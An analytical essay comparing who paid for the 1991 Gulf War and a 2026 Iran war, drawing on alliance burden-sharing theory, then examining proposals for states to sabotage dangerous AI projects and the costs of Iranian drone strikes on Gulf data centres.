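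His broadest claim came in an interview broadcast on 8 November, days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. In CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), Trump says voters disliked the war and the higher price of petrol. In IMRA's *Excerpts from 60 Minutes Interview with President Trump* (2026), he says the countries America had protected would "pay us back any and all costs" when the war was over, because they would not exist without America. He adds that Israel would not exist either.

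UA.News' *Trump says he intends to seek compensation for war with Iran*, summarising Al Jazeera, took this as the first time he had named Israel as a country that should pay. The transcript is less clear, because Trump singled out Israel as a country he had saved but did not directly say in that passage that it would be billed.

### How much would the partners owe?

Trump gave no figure. The table shows three official estimates of the American military cost, in billions of dollars. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is Congress's nonpartisan budget analyst, and Central Command runs American forces in the Middle East.

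| | Pentagon, to 29 June | CBO, to 1 August | Central Command, to mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing munitions | 22.3 | 21.7 | about 29 |
| Lost equipment | 3.7 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Operations, including fuel | 7.4 | 14.5 | about 11.9 |
| Total | 33.4 | 38.1 | 47.1 |

The June figures come from Formosa Deportiva's *Iran war has cost on average $246 million per day* (2026), a reposted news report. CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates* gives the CBO's costs for munitions and equipment, and the operations figure is what remains after subtracting these from the total. Central Command gave lawmakers the October figures, which appear in IBTimes UK's *Trump Demands Countries Protected by the US Must Repay*.

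These are all estimates of incremental cost. Xinhua's *Iran war costs U.S. 38 bln USD, says U.S. Congressional Budget Office* (2026) notes that the CBO left out the forces' basic operating costs and spending by other parts of the government. Adjusted for inflation, $47.1 billion is roughly a third of the Gulf War's incremental cost. Rich Gulf states could probably afford that $47.1 billion in an ordinary year.

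But they could reasonably ask what they were paying for. The CBO's operations figure is higher than Central Command's even though it covers a shorter period, possibly because the CBO included $2.7 billion for higher fuel prices, which American auditors also argued about in 1991. The estimates for lost equipment depend partly on what the Pentagon buys as replacements. The CBO estimated $1.9 billion but thought this could rise to $3.3 billion if newer aircraft replaced the lost ones. It also had to work without the Pentagon's help, according to The Korea Times' *Iran war cost hits $38 billion* (2026).

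Neither the CBO nor Central Command counted damage to American bases, though Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at bases in eight countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, did include base damage in *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, which put the war's cost at $34 billion to $42 billion. That estimate was made during a ceasefire, before the fighting resumed in July.

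A bill could also include spending that had little to do with the war. In June the administration asked Congress for $87.6 billion, including $67 billion for the Pentagon. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* concluded that most of the request was not for the war. A government that agreed to cover whatever Congress approved could therefore pay for ordinary American rearmament.

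### How 2026 differs from 1991

| | 1991 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the war | Kuwait needed foreign armies to recover its territory, and Saudi Arabia needed them for protection | The United States and Israel started it |
| Consultation | Saudi and American officers planned together for months, and the UN Security Council authorised force | Gulf states say that Washington did not tell them its plans |
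| When governments discussed money | Before the fighting and in its first weeks | From a month into the war, with firm demands only after four months |
| Who was attacked | Iraq occupied Kuwait before the coalition acted, then fired missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel | Iran attacked at least 11 countries after the first American and Israeli strikes |
| What the payers received | Kuwait's liberation and Saudi Arabia's safety | Missile defence and naval escorts, but no settlement with Iran by November |

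Congress, like the Gulf states, was left out of the decision. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, complained in a letter that the administration had neither notified Congress before the attack nor sought its authorisation (Boyle (2026)).

Gulf leaders gained some influence once the war was under way. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) reports that they had talked Trump out of one major escalation before they met him in New York on 22 September. By then he was considering whether to "annihilate" Iran's government. The Gulf leaders feared being drawn further into the war and losing American protection.

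High oil prices helped Saudi Arabia to pay in 1991 because it could still export its oil. In September 2026 the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, was over $109 a barrel, but Saudi Arabia had reportedly cancelled shipments after the closure of a major pipeline that bypassed the strait, which would limit how much it gained from the high price.

### Pledges and bills

The 1991 Gulf War doesn't quite fit the contrast between paying before a war and paying after it, because the largest pledges came once the air war had started.

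But the donors made their pledges before they knew how the war would end. Kuwait was still under occupation and was paying for its own liberation. The pledges were also mostly fixed sums, which limited what the donors could lose.

Trump asked for the opposite in November 2026. The war had already used up the missiles, so repayment could not change how it had gone, and "any and all costs" had no upper limit. A government that accepted those terms while the conflict continued would be agreeing to pay for American decisions it did not control. Washington would also have less reason to economise, because someone else would pay for further strikes.

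Asking for money after a war also weakens the United States' position, because it can no longer refuse to fight unless others contribute. It can only threaten to withhold something else, such as future protection or trade. That threat may still be powerful, as Japan's payments in 1991 suggest, and Gulf leaders would probably take it seriously given the fears they had in September.

The threat has limits, though, because the American bases in the Gulf also serve American purposes, and closing them would hurt the United States too. The Gulf states might also reasonably wonder how much protection they were buying, since Iran had just attacked them in a war that the United States started.

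### What did the partners get?

The case for repayment rests mainly on interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. The United States sent extra Patriot and THAAD batteries, its main ground-based defences against ballistic missiles, to protect its bases and its partners. By mid-July it had fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors and over 200 THAAD missiles, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Trump Says Nations Should Pay US For Iran War* (Cook, 2026). At about $4 million each, the Patriot interceptors alone cost about $6.8 billion.

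Interceptors are also scarce. The CBO estimated that rebuilding the stock would take at least five years, even with higher production, because factories lack rocket motors, explosives and skilled workers. Until then, the United States would be short of interceptors in a war with China, which has many missiles. It took that risk to defend other countries, and money would not remove it quickly. Eighteen American service members had also died by September.

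The interceptors used up to 1 August cost $13.1 billion, about a third of the CBO's total. The cruise missiles that the United States fired at targets on land cost another $7.3 billion. Even if every interceptor had protected another country, that would justify billing others for only about a third of the total, and some interceptors were defending American bases. Cook points out that nobody can easily tell how many interceptors protected each country.

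Israel's share was probably the largest. Formosa Deportiva reported a CBO estimate that the United States had used as much as two thirds of its interceptors since June 2025, largely helping to defend Israel. That period includes an earlier round of fighting with Iran. Israel also started the war jointly with the United States, so it can't claim that it had no say. On these grounds, the case for repayment is stronger against Israel than against any of the five Gulf states that Trump named in July.

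It was too early to charge the Gulf states for any lasting security they had gained from a weaker Iran. In July, Trump said that American forces had sunk 159 Iranian ships and destroyed most of Iran's capacity to make weapons. If that were true, Iran's neighbours would be safer for years. But Iran could still threaten shipping, and in November vessels still needed American protection in the strait. No agreement restricted Iran's nuclear programme.

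The case against repayment is that Iran attacked these countries because of the war. Tehran Times' *Trump's utter nonsense about Persian Gulf Arab states* claims that Iran would not have fired on its southern neighbours if American aircraft had not used bases there to bomb it. An Iranian newspaper has an interest in blaming the United States for Iranian missiles, and Iran chose to fire them. But Iran's attacks on these states followed the American and Israeli strikes, which supports part of the argument. A letter published by Senator Kaine's office mentions strikes on bases in Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the Emirates and Iraq.

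A host state accepts some risk when it lets another country keep troops on its territory, and the Gulf states had benefited from American protection for decades. It is much less clear that they had agreed to pay for any war the United States might choose to start from the region. They had already supplied the bases, suffered damage and lost oil and gas revenue. If responsibility for starting the war decides who should pay, the Gulf states have a stronger claim against the United States than it has against them.

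Charging Iran would avoid that argument, and the June plan to use Iranian assets would have done this in part, by compensating the Gulf states for damage much as the UN made Iraq compensate Kuwait after the Gulf War. But Iran, unlike Iraq, had not accepted liability, and there was no mechanism like the UN's control of Iraqi oil revenue to collect the money.

Trump also argued that the United States no longer needed the region's oil and was protecting the strait for its allies. But the war raised petrol prices in the United States too. In mid-September a gallon cost about $4.33, $1.15 more than a year earlier. The CBO expected the war to add half a percentage point to American inflation by early 2027. American forces protecting tankers were therefore helping American consumers as well as foreign ones, as they had in the 1980s.

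### Has anyone agreed to pay?

In the interview Trump claimed that he had already told the countries concerned and that they would pay, "100%". He did not name them or give amounts or dates. IBTimes UK reported after the broadcast that no government had confirmed that it had accepted the demand or arranged to repay.

Neil Quilliam, an analyst at the British think tank Chatham House, expected the Gulf states to resist quietly, according to UA.News. That would make sense for governments that disliked the demand but still wanted American missile defences, so a Gulf ruler's public silence does not necessarily mean he has agreed.

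Other analysts thought Washington might present new Gulf investments or arms purchases as compensation, as Trump had already done when he dropped the cargo fee. Neither would repay the war's cost as the cash of 1991 did. Investors expect a return, and their money goes to a company or a project, so the Pentagon would still have to ask Congress to fund its missiles. Gulf purchases of American interceptors could worsen the shortage if they competed with the Pentagon's orders for the same limited production.

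Israel may lose money without agreeing to repay anything. On the day of the midterm elections, Trump said the United States would stop military aid to Israel by the end of 2026. The aid is worth $3.8 billion a year under an agreement that runs until 2028, so ending it early could save Washington $7 billion to $8 billion. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office appeared to accept this. Netanyahu had already said he wanted to end Israel's dependence on the aid, but over about ten years. Israel was due to spend all of the money with American arms companies, so some of the loss would fall on them.

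## What explains who pays and who fights?

In 1991 the United States received almost all the money that other governments had pledged to it, but by November 2026 no government had confirmed that it would repay the cost of the Iran war. Economists began trying to explain such differences in the 1960s, when they studied NATO's peacetime budgets.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that national self-interest could explain why the large members of NATO then spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the small ones did. Some people put the difference down to American moral superiority instead.

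### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Their argument is about collective goods. A good is collective if everyone who wants it benefits once someone provides it, including those who paid nothing, or if one more state can enjoy it at little extra cost. An open sea lane is an example.

Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that both want to keep a strait open, and that each patrol ship costs $8 million. Big Atlantis has twice the economy and values each ship twice as much. Every extra ship is worth less than the one before. (The figures, in millions of dollars, are invented.)

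| Ship | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Third | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fifth | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Acting alone, Big Atlantis would send four ships and Little Atlantis would send three. But if Little Atlantis sends three, Big Atlantis needs to add only one. With that ship on patrol, Little Atlantis needs to send only two, so Big Atlantis adds another, and so on until Big Atlantis sends all four. Little Atlantis then gets a third of the benefit and sends no ships.

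The patrol is also too small. A fifth ship would be worth $9 million to the two states together, more than it costs, but neither will send it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser propose that allies split the cost of each addition in proportion to what they gain from it. If Big Atlantis paid two thirds of the cost of the fifth ship and Little Atlantis one third, each would gain more than it paid.

This example exaggerates the imbalance. Little Atlantis saves money by relying on its ally and would probably spend some of it on ships, though still less than its proportionate share. Even if the two states were equally rich, the one more worried about the strait would pay more than its share.

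Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception to the uneven sharing of burdens. In an all-out war, a state may put everything it can into its defence however much its allies do. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. Kuwait's government was in a similar position in 1990, which may be why it paid so much even though American troops were already on their way.

They tested the model on 14 NATO members in 1964, comparing each country's rank by national income with its rank by the share of income it spent on defence. The correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Portugal fits worst, because it had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.73.

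### What contributors get for themselves

Portugal's army served a purely national purpose as well as NATO's common one, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that such national benefits make allies spend more and share the burden more evenly. They also concluded that allies who distrust one another may end up with larger forces.

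Later economists built these private benefits into the theory. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, separate deterrence, which protects every ally at once, from benefits that go to one state alone, such as those from Britain's garrison in the Falklands. Troops guarding a border fall in between, because they can't guard another border at the same time. The larger the private share of the benefits, the more closely each ally's spending should match what it gains. Sandler and Murdoch found no evidence that large NATO members bore a disproportionate share of the defense burden between 1990 and 1999, though they expected that older pattern to return.

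Large states also have private benefits. Critics of the idea that small allies exploit large ones point out that high spending can strengthen a large ally's dominance and support its arms industry, according to a summary on the international relations website E-IR.

In an enforcement operation, the main private benefits are often protection and influence. A powerful ally can withhold these from states that don't help, whereas it can't withhold the benefits of an open strait. Suppose Little Atlantis would earn goodwill worth $7 million by sending one ship. With that goodwill included, the ship would be worth $10 million to it even with four already on patrol, so it sends one. Big Atlantis can then bring one of its own ships home, which makes the burden more even but leaves the patrol the same size.

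Differences in ability also matter. Hinkley (1991), in *Costs of Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, notes that free riding shifts the burden towards the states that value the result most and those best able to provide it. The United States could move an army to the Gulf and Japan could raise money, so each had some reason to supply what it had. Ability doesn't explain why Germany, which had a capable army, sent none of it to fight Iraq. Hinkley also concluded that nobody could measure whether the shares were out of proportion, since there is no agreed price for Kuwait's sovereignty or for stability in the region.

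### Five explanations of 1991

Andrew Bennett, Joseph Lepgold and Danny Unger tested five hypotheses on the Gulf War coalition in *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War*, including Olson and Zeckhauser's collective action hypothesis. The threat hypothesis is that states give more when the target endangers them. The dependence hypothesis is that states give because they need the coalition leader's protection and fear losing it more than being dragged into the leader's war.

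The other two hypotheses are about what happens inside a country. One is about the strength of the state, where a strong state is one whose leaders can act without much interference from parliament or the public. The other, the domestic politics hypothesis, is about bargaining within the government, where officials often defend the interests of their own ministries.

The table compares these hypotheses with what governments did in 1990 and 1991.

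| Hypothesis | Amount | Kind of contribution | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Fits the large American force, but not the $16.5 billion from Japan and Germany | Says little | Fits Japan, which waited for others to act |
| Threat from Iraq | Fits Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, but not Japan | Fits the Saudi bases | Fits badly, since Saudi Arabia paid more slowly than Germany |
| Dependence on the United States | Fits Japan, Germany and the Gulf states, but not Syria | Fits badly, since Washington wanted people from Japan and got money | Fits Japan, whose pledges followed American requests |
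| Strength of the state | Fits badly, since Japan's weak government still paid $10 billion | Fits Egypt, which sent troops, and Japan, which could not | Fits Japan's wait for parliament's approval |
| Domestic politics | Fits Japan's low first offer, which its Finance Ministry had talked down | Fits the failure of Japan's bill to send personnel | Fits Japan's delays |

Threat and dependence best explain how much a country gave, while the two domestic hypotheses best explain what it gave and when. The collective action hypothesis fits Japan and Germany worst, because it predicts that both would give very little once the United States had sent its army.

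Bennett and his co-authors thought Japan came closest to a decisive case for the dependence hypothesis. Japan depended so heavily on the United States that a refusal to contribute would have seriously undermined the hypothesis. They call this a "most-likely" case, and passing such an easy test gives only moderate support. The best support would come from a state with little dependence that contributed anyway, for reasons that only its dependence could explain. They found no case that could settle the matter.

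They also describe what a dependent government can do under foreign pressure. Its leaders can campaign at home for a large contribution, give the idea token support, try to keep the issue out of domestic politics, or refuse because the public is too hostile. If the country is truly dependent, only exceptional opposition should make it refuse. Kaifu's government combined more than one of these responses when it agreed to contribute money but gave up on sending people after a half-hearted campaign.

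Egypt and France had more freedom. President Hosni Mubarak dismissed the commander of Egypt's forces in Saudi Arabia for taking too soft a public line on Iraq. In France, Defence Minister Jean-Pierre Chevènement opposed turning the embargo into a blockade, but his government authorised force that August. One French official worried that an American success would "leave no room for us to operate there". That worry looks more like a wish for influence than a need for protection, so the dependence hypothesis may be too narrow.

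In *National Behaviour in Multilateral Military Operations*, Haesebrouck (2018) reviewed four later books on other coalitions, including the one that invaded Iraq in 2003, and concluded that most of the 1994 findings applied beyond the Gulf War.

### Who took part in Libya?

The United States could have carried out most of the Libya operation but chose not to. *NATO Burden Sharing in Libya* (Haesebrouck 2017) combines ideas about collective action, threat, alliances and domestic constraints to explain which NATO members contributed.

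He used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that reliably go with an outcome. In the version he used, a researcher scores each country from 0 to 1 on each condition. A country that scores 0.8 for having a left-wing government and 0.6 for having enough resources gets 0.6, the lower of the two, for the combination. A combination counts as one explanation if the countries that score high on it also took part. Several combinations can lead to the same result, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that every government had the same reasons.

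Haesebrouck found different combinations for the left and the right:

- Left-wing governments took part if they had the resources to contribute significantly to protecting civilians, and either highly valued their alliance with the United States or had no election coming soon.
- Right-wing governments took part only if the crisis threatened their countries' interests or if the operation needed them to succeed.

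The left was therefore more willing to join than the right, contrary to the usual view. Left-wing voters may have found the campaign easier to support than an ordinary war because its stated purpose was to protect civilians.

The findings fit Norway, whose centre-left government bombed Libya, and Germany, whose centre-right government stayed out. Denmark and Canada are harder to fit, because both had centre-right governments and are far from Libya, yet each flew at least a tenth of the strike sorties. They fit only if the operation could not have succeeded without them. Their aircraft were useful, but it is easier to call a contribution critical after a country has made it than before.

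The difference between left and right did not reappear in the next large air campaign, against the armed group Islamic State. The United States began bombing in August 2014 and gathered more than 60 partners, but by July 2015 only 13 countries had taken part in offensive air operations. Haesebrouck, in *Democratic Participation in the Air Strikes Against Islamic State*, expected right-wing governments to be more willing to take part but found no convincing evidence that party politics mattered. Countries were more likely to strike if they wanted good relations with Washington, or if many of their citizens had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq, since some might return to carry out attacks. They were less likely to strike if parliament had a large say in sending troops.

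The same study also suggests that dependence on American protection does not always lead a state to fight alongside the United States. Countries close to Russia relied heavily on that protection but did not join the strikes, perhaps because they wanted to keep their forces at home after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Georgia had the same neighbour and the same need for American support, but it sent troops to one of the most dangerous parts of Afghanistan. Dependence can evidently make a state more or less willing to join a distant war, depending on how urgent the danger at home seems.

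Haesebrouck draws on the political scientist Jens Ringsmose's distinction between allies that see their contributions as a way to secure American protection and those that see them as a way to gain political influence. This helps explain why states value the United States differently. Allies seeking influence can contribute less when they disagree with a war because their safety isn't immediately at stake, though they may lose influence.

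### What do leaders buy when they pay?

In the Atlantis example, Big Atlantis would gain nothing by paying Little Atlantis $8 million to replace one of its own ships. Paying makes sense only if the partner's forces are cheaper or bring something the leader can't supply. Henke gives examples of both.

The United States fought in Korea from 1950 with 16 other countries that sent ground troops. Secretary of State Dean Acheson doubted they would help much militarily. He wanted them mainly to show the world, especially the Soviet Union, that other countries supported the war. Colombia was keen to fight communism but couldn't afford it, so the United States provided $500,000 a month and equipment for its 1,068 ground troops.

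After China entered the war, the Pentagon also wanted more foreign troops to save American lives. In 1951, South Africa threatened to withdraw unless it got new jets. Losing South Africa would have embarrassed the United States, which sold it aircraft worth $58,000 each for $5,447 and began protecting it from criticism of apartheid at the United Nations.

Cost mattered more in Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson wanted Asian partners so that the war would not look like a white man's war, but subsidising foreign soldiers was also cheaper than sending more Americans. Thailand received about $50 million a year for some 10,000 troops, or about $5,000 per soldier annually, plus substantial equipment. Australia and New Zealand asked for nothing in return for their troops.

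In 1991 some of the payments bought access and political cover. Turkey controlled bases and a pipeline, and the United States offered it $8.3 billion in direct aid and $8 billion in military equipment, on top of free oil from the Gulf states. Syria, whose presence helped show that this was more than a Western war, received about $2.2 billion and an easing of American sanctions. Jordan received roughly $1 billion for tacit co-operation alone. The contributions that the United States collected also served a political purpose in Washington. Baker later recalled that the cost of the war had been one of the main arguments against it in Congress, and that collecting foreign money, which he called "doing the tin cup", had helped defeat that argument.

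Turkey also shows the limits of payment. The large American offer of 2003 persuaded the Turkish government but not enough members of parliament, which turned it down. The two governments then negotiated a smaller role for Turkey in return for $8.5 billion in loans.

Henke's evidence shows that payments were common, but it is weaker on how often they changed a government's decision. She chose examples that illustrated her categories well, and some of the governments wanted to fight anyway. Colombia, for example, had offered a frigate before Washington explained its reimbursement policy, so it would presumably have sent at least that ship without a subsidy.

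She also notes that Bennett, Lepgold and Unger treated such payments as disguised coercion. The two ideas are compatible, because Washington could offer a weak partner aid while implying that the partner would lose American support if it refused.

### How much can these cases settle?

The theories agree on more than their authors' disputes suggest. A state is likely to contribute if it badly wants the result or needs something from the leader. Its laws and politics then influence whether it sends money or people. The side that needs the other more tends to pay, which is why other states paid Washington in 1991 and Washington paid other states in 2003. Money could also move in both directions within one coalition. In 1991, Egypt and Syria received payments while other members paid Washington.

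The theories conflict most over the role of the largest state. If size decides, the United States should have dominated the Libyan campaign. Aspenia Online, an Italian foreign affairs site, counts about 5,300 American sorties out of NATO's 26,500, fewer than France's 5,600. This may still fit Olson and Zeckhauser's model, which depends on how much each state values the result, because Obama probably cared less about Libya than the French and British governments did. But that argument is circular if the main evidence of how much a state cares is how much it contributed. A proper test would measure a government's interest before it decides, for instance from its trade, its distance from the target or its internal records.

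There are also too few cases to test so many possible causes. Haesebrouck's explanation of Libya uses six conditions: a government's politics, its resources, its view of the American alliance, the election calendar, the threat to its interests and whether the operation needed it. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, but NATO had only 28 members, so most combinations had no country to test them. A study of one war can also mislead, because a condition that separated joiners from abstainers in that war may not matter in the next, as seems to have happened with party politics.

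The cases are also not independent. Japan sent minesweepers after the 1991 war partly because it had been criticized for sending only money, and the Dutch were cautious over Libya partly because the previous government had collapsed over Afghanistan. Researchers who compare governments within one operation can easily miss what those governments learned from earlier ones.

The American demand that the Gulf states repay the cost of the Iran war could test the dependence hypothesis better than Japan's case did. The Gulf states rely on American protection at least as much as Japan did in 1991, so by the reasoning of Bennett and his co-authors, a lasting refusal to pay would count heavily against the hypothesis. Even this test could be inconclusive, because Washington might accept arms purchases or investments as payment, and the Gulf states might have made them anyway.

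## What costs and risks would coercion against an AI project create?

Some researchers expect states to threaten force over artificial intelligence, as they have over territory, sea lanes, weapons and the safety of civilians. An AI project here means a state's or company's effort to build an AI system that other states consider unacceptably dangerous. The attack itself might cost little compared with the 1991 Gulf War. Most of the expense would come before and after it, and much of that would fall on people who had no part in the decision to attack.

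### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for coercion against an AI project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and a technology executive.

Suppose one state is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that understands this should not make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position and that no treaty is needed to create it.

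They rank the possible measures by severity, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks. Physical attacks come next, either on data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, or on the power plants that supply them. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also suggest ways to keep the stand-off from becoming a war. Rivals would make clear in advance how they might escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacked a site that only ran consumer services. Several states might share control of an off-switch.

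In this scheme, a project can expect an attack if *any* rival considers it too dangerous. Unlike the coalitions of 1991 and 2011, a state with the right capabilities could sabotage an AI project without asking anyone for aircraft, bases or money. It also wouldn't need to consult the countries that might suffer the consequences.

### Finding the project in time

The threat works only if rivals can see a dangerous project and tell it apart from a harmless one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that rivals will remain able to do so. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. They think projects are probably easy to see at present because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. But the threat also requires AI developers to be secure enough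 to keep their models from non-state groups, yet insecure enough for rival governments to follow their progress and interfere.

Satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons stocks that turned out not to exist, even though inspectors can physically search for weapons.

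A coalition would also have to act before training finished, when the evidence of danger is weakest, because destroying the data centre afterwards would not destroy copies of the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

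### Buried and scattered computers

A government that expects an attack can bury its computers or spread them out. Hendrycks and his co-authors think burial is impractical. By their estimate, an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and a project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction. The cost looks less prohibitive than it did in early 2025. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* puts Amazon's capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for AI. The delay may deter burial more than the cost does, since a state in a race can't easily spare the extra years.

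Dispersal is probably the more serious difficulty. Barnett describes research on distributed training, which could let many small clusters do the work of a large one. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year in the estimates he cites. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years, assuming a training run of the same length. At the high end, one chip would be enough before the three years were over.

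The range is so wide that nobody can say how long the method would keep working. Developers will keep building huge data centres because they use each efficiency gain to train more capable systems. But a state that wanted only to reach a fixed, dangerous level of capability could do so with less and less equipment, in places that rivals would find harder to notice.

### Escalation and resolve

Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures and rate the risk of war as high in two of them, a world of mutual sabotage threats and an American government race for control of AI. They rate the risk as low under an agreed international halt, which they favour, so they are not neutral. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also list preventive war among the ways a race could end in catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably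 bad. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that equals the most competent people in every cognitive field. They think war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others, but they allow that carefully designed deterrence might be a safer alternative to racing.

Rivals can agree in advance on the order of escalation, but the state under attack chooses its own response and may not be able to tell a limited attack from the start of a larger one. Covert sabotage is safer in this respect but a poor deterrent, because managers who blame a failure on bad luck have no reason to stop the project.

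Governments may also lack the resolve to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention, as a precedent for preventive action, that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. An attack on an AI project would be even harder to decide on, because the danger is more disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest. And since every rival would benefit if another acted, each has a reason to wait, much as Little Atlantis left the patrols to its larger ally.

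The Iran war is evidence on the other side, because the United States and Israel attacked without waiting for partners or for Iran to build a nuclear weapon. But Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could. The threat is therefore more believable against a smaller country that hosts an AI project than against China or the United States, which have the most advanced projects.

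### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports direct hits on two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby. Water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

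Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the data centre strikes and said the sites supported the American military. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Although Iran wanted to punish support for a war, not to stop an AI project, the strikes are the best available evidence of what an attack on data centres costs and who pays.

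AWS divides each region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. The drones impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which was more than the system could handle. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem reported outages. Many of the affected firms had no real business in the Middle East and had not known that their work passed through it.

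In September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain facilities or one of the Emirati zones (Dalatey, 2026, *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War*). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had set up again elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who stored data only in the lost zone no longer have it.

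The only published figure for Amazon's loss is about $150 million. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* attributes it to credits that Amazon gave its customers, so it leaves out the buildings and equipment. Insurers probably paid little. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) cites a specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher who says commercial policies normally exclude war, though Amazon may have bought separate cover. Customers paid to move their work.

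Amazon could easily afford the credits, which equal about six hours of its planned investment for 2026. Its share price rose by about 3 percent after the attack. Analysts expected customers to start paying for backup in more than one region.

Insurers reacted more sharply. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports the broker Aon's estimate that the annual price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 to $5 million. Before the war, a developer could insure a single data centre for up to $3 billion, but by April the limit was probably about $100 million.

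The Emirates began to adapt, as critics of MAIM would expect. Officials considered dispersing a planned AI complex, putting parts of it underground and placing anti-drone defences nearby. If they go ahead, any later attack will be harder.

### Why the losses could exceed the cost of the operation

The damaged Amazon sites were ordinary cloud facilities, and AI data centres tend to be far larger. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity, including chips. The planned complex in Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts. OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of it but still had not signed a lease in September.

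The table compares these sums with the cost of earlier operations, in billions of dollars at the prices of the time.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Seven countries' spending on the Libya campaign, 2011 | about 2.4 |
| American military cost of the Iran war, to mid-October 2026 | 47.1 |
| One gigawatt of AI computing | at least 50 |
| Amazon's capital spending, 2026 | 220 |
| The planned Abu Dhabi complex, at $50 billion a gigawatt | at least 250 |

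An operation the size of the Libya campaign could therefore destroy property worth twenty times what it cost. The attacker pays for fuel, weapons and extra wages, while the owner loses several years' investment concentrated in a few buildings. In the Gulf the gap was wider still. Three drones at $30,000 each would have cost $90,000, about a seventeen-hundredth of the credits that Amazon gave its customers. (The true ratio is lower, since Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates and most of them hit no data centre.)

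Chips make up most of the value. DroneXL puts the basic cost of a data centre, before equipment, at about $12 billion a gigawatt. If that figure is comparable with the estimated total of $50 billion, the other $38 billion is mainly equipment, which is slow to replace because the industry is short of it. Amazon's chief executive told investors that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026. Customers who lost a large data centre would compete for capacity elsewhere and push up the price, as oil importers would have done if the Gulf's supply had stopped in the 1980s.

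An attack that halted a data centre without destroying its chips would waste much less money than one that destroyed them. If $38 billion of equipment lasts five years, each idle month costs the owner about $630 million. Two years of idleness would cost less than half as much as destroying the equipment. So there is an economic case for the milder measures as well as a military one.

A coalition that sets out to wreck a project might not count the owner's loss as a cost, but the owner could be a company from one of its member countries. American firms run or rent much of the computing in the Gulf, so an attack on a project there could destroy American property and cut off customers in countries that had supported the attack.

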